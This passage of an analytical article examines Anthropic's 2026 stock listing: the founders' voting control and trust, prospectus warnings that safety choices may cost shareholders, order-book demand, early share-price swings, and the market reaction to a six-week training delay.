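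Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else obtains the trust's share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a weak safeguard, because the duty to pursue a public benefit is hard to enforce.

### Critics who want stronger shareholders

Other critics think the structure gives shareholders too little power. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long objected to founders having far more votes than their financial stakes justify. It wrote a letter of concern about Elon Musk's control of SpaceX before the company went public. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told DT Next that the council would "wait and see" how Anthropic's arrangement worked, but added that founders with so many votes are accountable only to themselves.

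Giving shareholders little power doesn't necessarily make a company safer. The Straits Times notes that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Those shareholders couldn't outvote Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

The same problem could arise with more dangerous technology. In the earlier example of a costly safety delay, a pension scheme with 5% of its portfolio in an AI company gained from the delay, while an investor whose whole portfolio was in the company lost. Anthropic's structure takes power from shareholders like the pension scheme and gives it to founders whose wealth is mostly in one company. That makes the company more cautious only if the founders care about things other than money. Their charitable pledge is some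 evidence that they do, though a charity also benefits when the shares it will receive rise in value.

### What the prospectus told buyers

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned buyers that its directors might act against the company's short-term or long-term financial interests, and that its shares could lose value as a result. The mention of long-term interests is unusual because executives usually argue that spending on safety will eventually pay off, while Anthropic was telling investors that sometimes it might not.

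The examples Anthropic gave were mild. It had released its Mythos Preview model to only a limited group because the model was so good at hacking, and it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. But computing power is scarce, so a company that cared only about profit might also have skipped a less promising product.

Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He suspects that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks it played down how much it would give up for safety. If he is right, buyers who relied on the prospectus would have underestimated both the danger and how much the founders' response to it could cost them.

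By his account, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that rivals would beat it if it didn't. Yet Amodei had cited early signs of AI improving itself as a reason to slow down in his September essay. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. If every developer has to automate its research or lose, only an agreement among them can slow the process, and Anthropic did say that pacing would have to cover the whole industry. It promised to carry out only one part alone, which was admitting outside evaluators.

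Anthropic had already moved in this direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A buyer who read both documents could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was unlikely to pause for long on its own.

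Its contracts also make a long pause expensive. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of these agreements. That averages $45–64 billion a year, compared with revenue running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter. Shareholders can't outvote a decision to pause, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers during the pause. It could use some of the idle computers to serve customers or do safety research.

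### How strong the demand was

Anthropic raised the price and size of the offering in the final weeks. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares and sold 980 million. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy more, which added $12.2 billion. Including the private sale to technology companies, Anthropic raised almost $120 billion, and its reserves rose to around $250 billion.

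Investors ordered more than $500 billion of shares, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. That is about six times the $81.3 billion on offer, or nearly eight times the smaller offering Anthropic first planned, valued at the top of its price range. Neither multiple is a good measure of how much stock investors want. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a sixth of its order may order $600 million. If many funds do this, total orders will greatly exceed the amount investors want to own.

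The buyers were also a mixed group. According to Mint, the Financial Times reported that the company favoured its existing investors, including venture funds, when it allocated shares. Some could sell part of their holdings on the first day if they agreed to keep the rest for longer. A venture fund on those terms might have bought new shares mainly to sell some of its old ones.

The price then moved so much that any single day's price was a misleading guide to investors' opinions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that the shares closed below the offering price on their fourth day. By 4 December they had reached a record, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German site for private investors.

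| Date | Closing price | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day of trading, after opening at $111.50 |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the $83 offering price |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Rebound from a low of $73.85 two days earlier |
| 30 November | $106.45 | MSCI adds Anthropic to its world indices; Amodei reportedly delays a training run |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Technology companies back a faster move to stronger encryption after AI advances in the underlying mathematics |
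| 4 December | $126.00 | Reports that OpenAI has missed its revenue target |

Analysts offered several explanations for the early fall. The whole market had dropped, interest rates were rising, and investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off. Some blamed the way Anthropic had distributed the shares. Others pointed out that the banks had used their option so early that they could no longer use it to support the price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* adds that each of the Amodei siblings had sold the banks shares worth more than $280 million. Each sold only about 1.4% of their holding, so the sales are weak evidence of how confident they are in the company.

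None of these explanations involves the trust or the founders' votes. The voting rules stayed the same throughout, so they can't have caused the price to fall 16% in three trading days and then rise by more than half in seven.

The fall fits Edward Miller's argument that a share's price drops when more shares need buyers. Holders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day. But the wider market was also falling, and the later recovery shows that other news could easily outweigh the extra supply. A second test comes on 15 December, when insiders may sell up to 303 million more shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. Index funds will complicate that test because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. A companion article, also called *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), reports JPMorgan's estimate that funds following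 the index will have to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares.

### A training delay after the listing

*Anthropic Aktie* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next large model, to develop it safely, and proposed more government oversight. If the report is accurate, Anthropic did alone, on a small scale, what it had told investors the whole industry would have to do together. The delay is compatible with the February policy, under which a company with a comfortable lead might still pause. Anthropic may have had such a lead, since in October Mowshowitz had judged its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, clearly the best available.

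The shares rose 15.9% that day, while the Nasdaq gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie* suggests that investors saw the delay as a sign of strength. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, also partly credits Amodei's safety proposals, suggesting that they reassured investors who worried about how carefully Anthropic develops its models.

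Both articles list other causes, though. MSCI's decision meant that index funds had to buy the shares, and several banks had just recommended them, with one setting a target of $135. The shares had also risen 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement. With so much good news, the delay could have lowered the price by several percent without anyone noticing.

A six-week delay shouldn't cost shareholders much. If it postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors discount those profits at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less. In the earlier example, the investor with all her money in one company would pay at most about that much to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The delay would cost more if a competitor used the time to win over customers, and less if it prevented an accident.

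Chip shares also rose that day, after falling 5.9% in September when Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown. A short wait by one company, most of whose computing contracts can't be cancelled, threatens very few chip orders compared with the years of orders threatened by a proposal to slow every developer.

### Why buyers accepted the founders' control

Perhaps many buyers paid little attention to Anthropic's governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and DT Next reports that few of them asked about governance. This is only one man's experience, and a manager with questions about voting rights would probably ask a lawyer instead of an engineer. But it contrasts with the weekend in 2023 when Israel was asked such questions repeatedly. Investors seem to take an interest in a company's governance when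 they have just seen it cost someone money.

Others had evidently considered the structure and bought anyway. In a report published before the prospectus, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 and expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the Amodeis got founder control. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, told DT Next, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Investors who think this way might discount the shares because they have no power and still pay $83, so the high price doesn't show that they thought the structure was harmless.

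A buyer could also have expected the safeguards never to cost her any money. The founders own shares worth billions of dollars, their business plan depends on building more capable AI quickly, and the safety decisions they describe in the prospectus have cost little. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as indifference does. The two are hard to tell apart because someone who expects a rule never to matter has no reason to ask about it.

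The most favourable reading is that buyers thought the structure would make money. Anthropic claims in its prospectus that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", and businesses may prefer to buy from a developer they trust. Underwood agreed with the company's priorities but thought its willingness to choose safety over profit might put some investors off. The rise on 30 November fits the favourable reading, but other news that day makes it much weaker evidence.

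A more expensive decision would help to distinguish these interpretations. Suppose the directors held back a finished model for six months while OpenAI and Google released theirs. If Anthropic's shares fell only by the value of the lost sales, buyers had probably allowed for such decisions. If the shares fell much further, many buyers must have only just learned that the founders meant what they said. If the shares rose, buyers might value caution for its own sake, or they might be relieved to have avoided an accident.

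Shareholders who disliked the decision could do little except sell. The Financial Times' analysis, relayed by Mint, suggests that a weak share price may not change the managers' priorities much now that they have raised so much money. It could still affect them through their staff, many of whom own shares. OpenAI's board resisted its investors but gave in to its employees. If Anthropic's share price fell for a long time, its employees would have the same grievance as the other shareholders and much more power to act on it.
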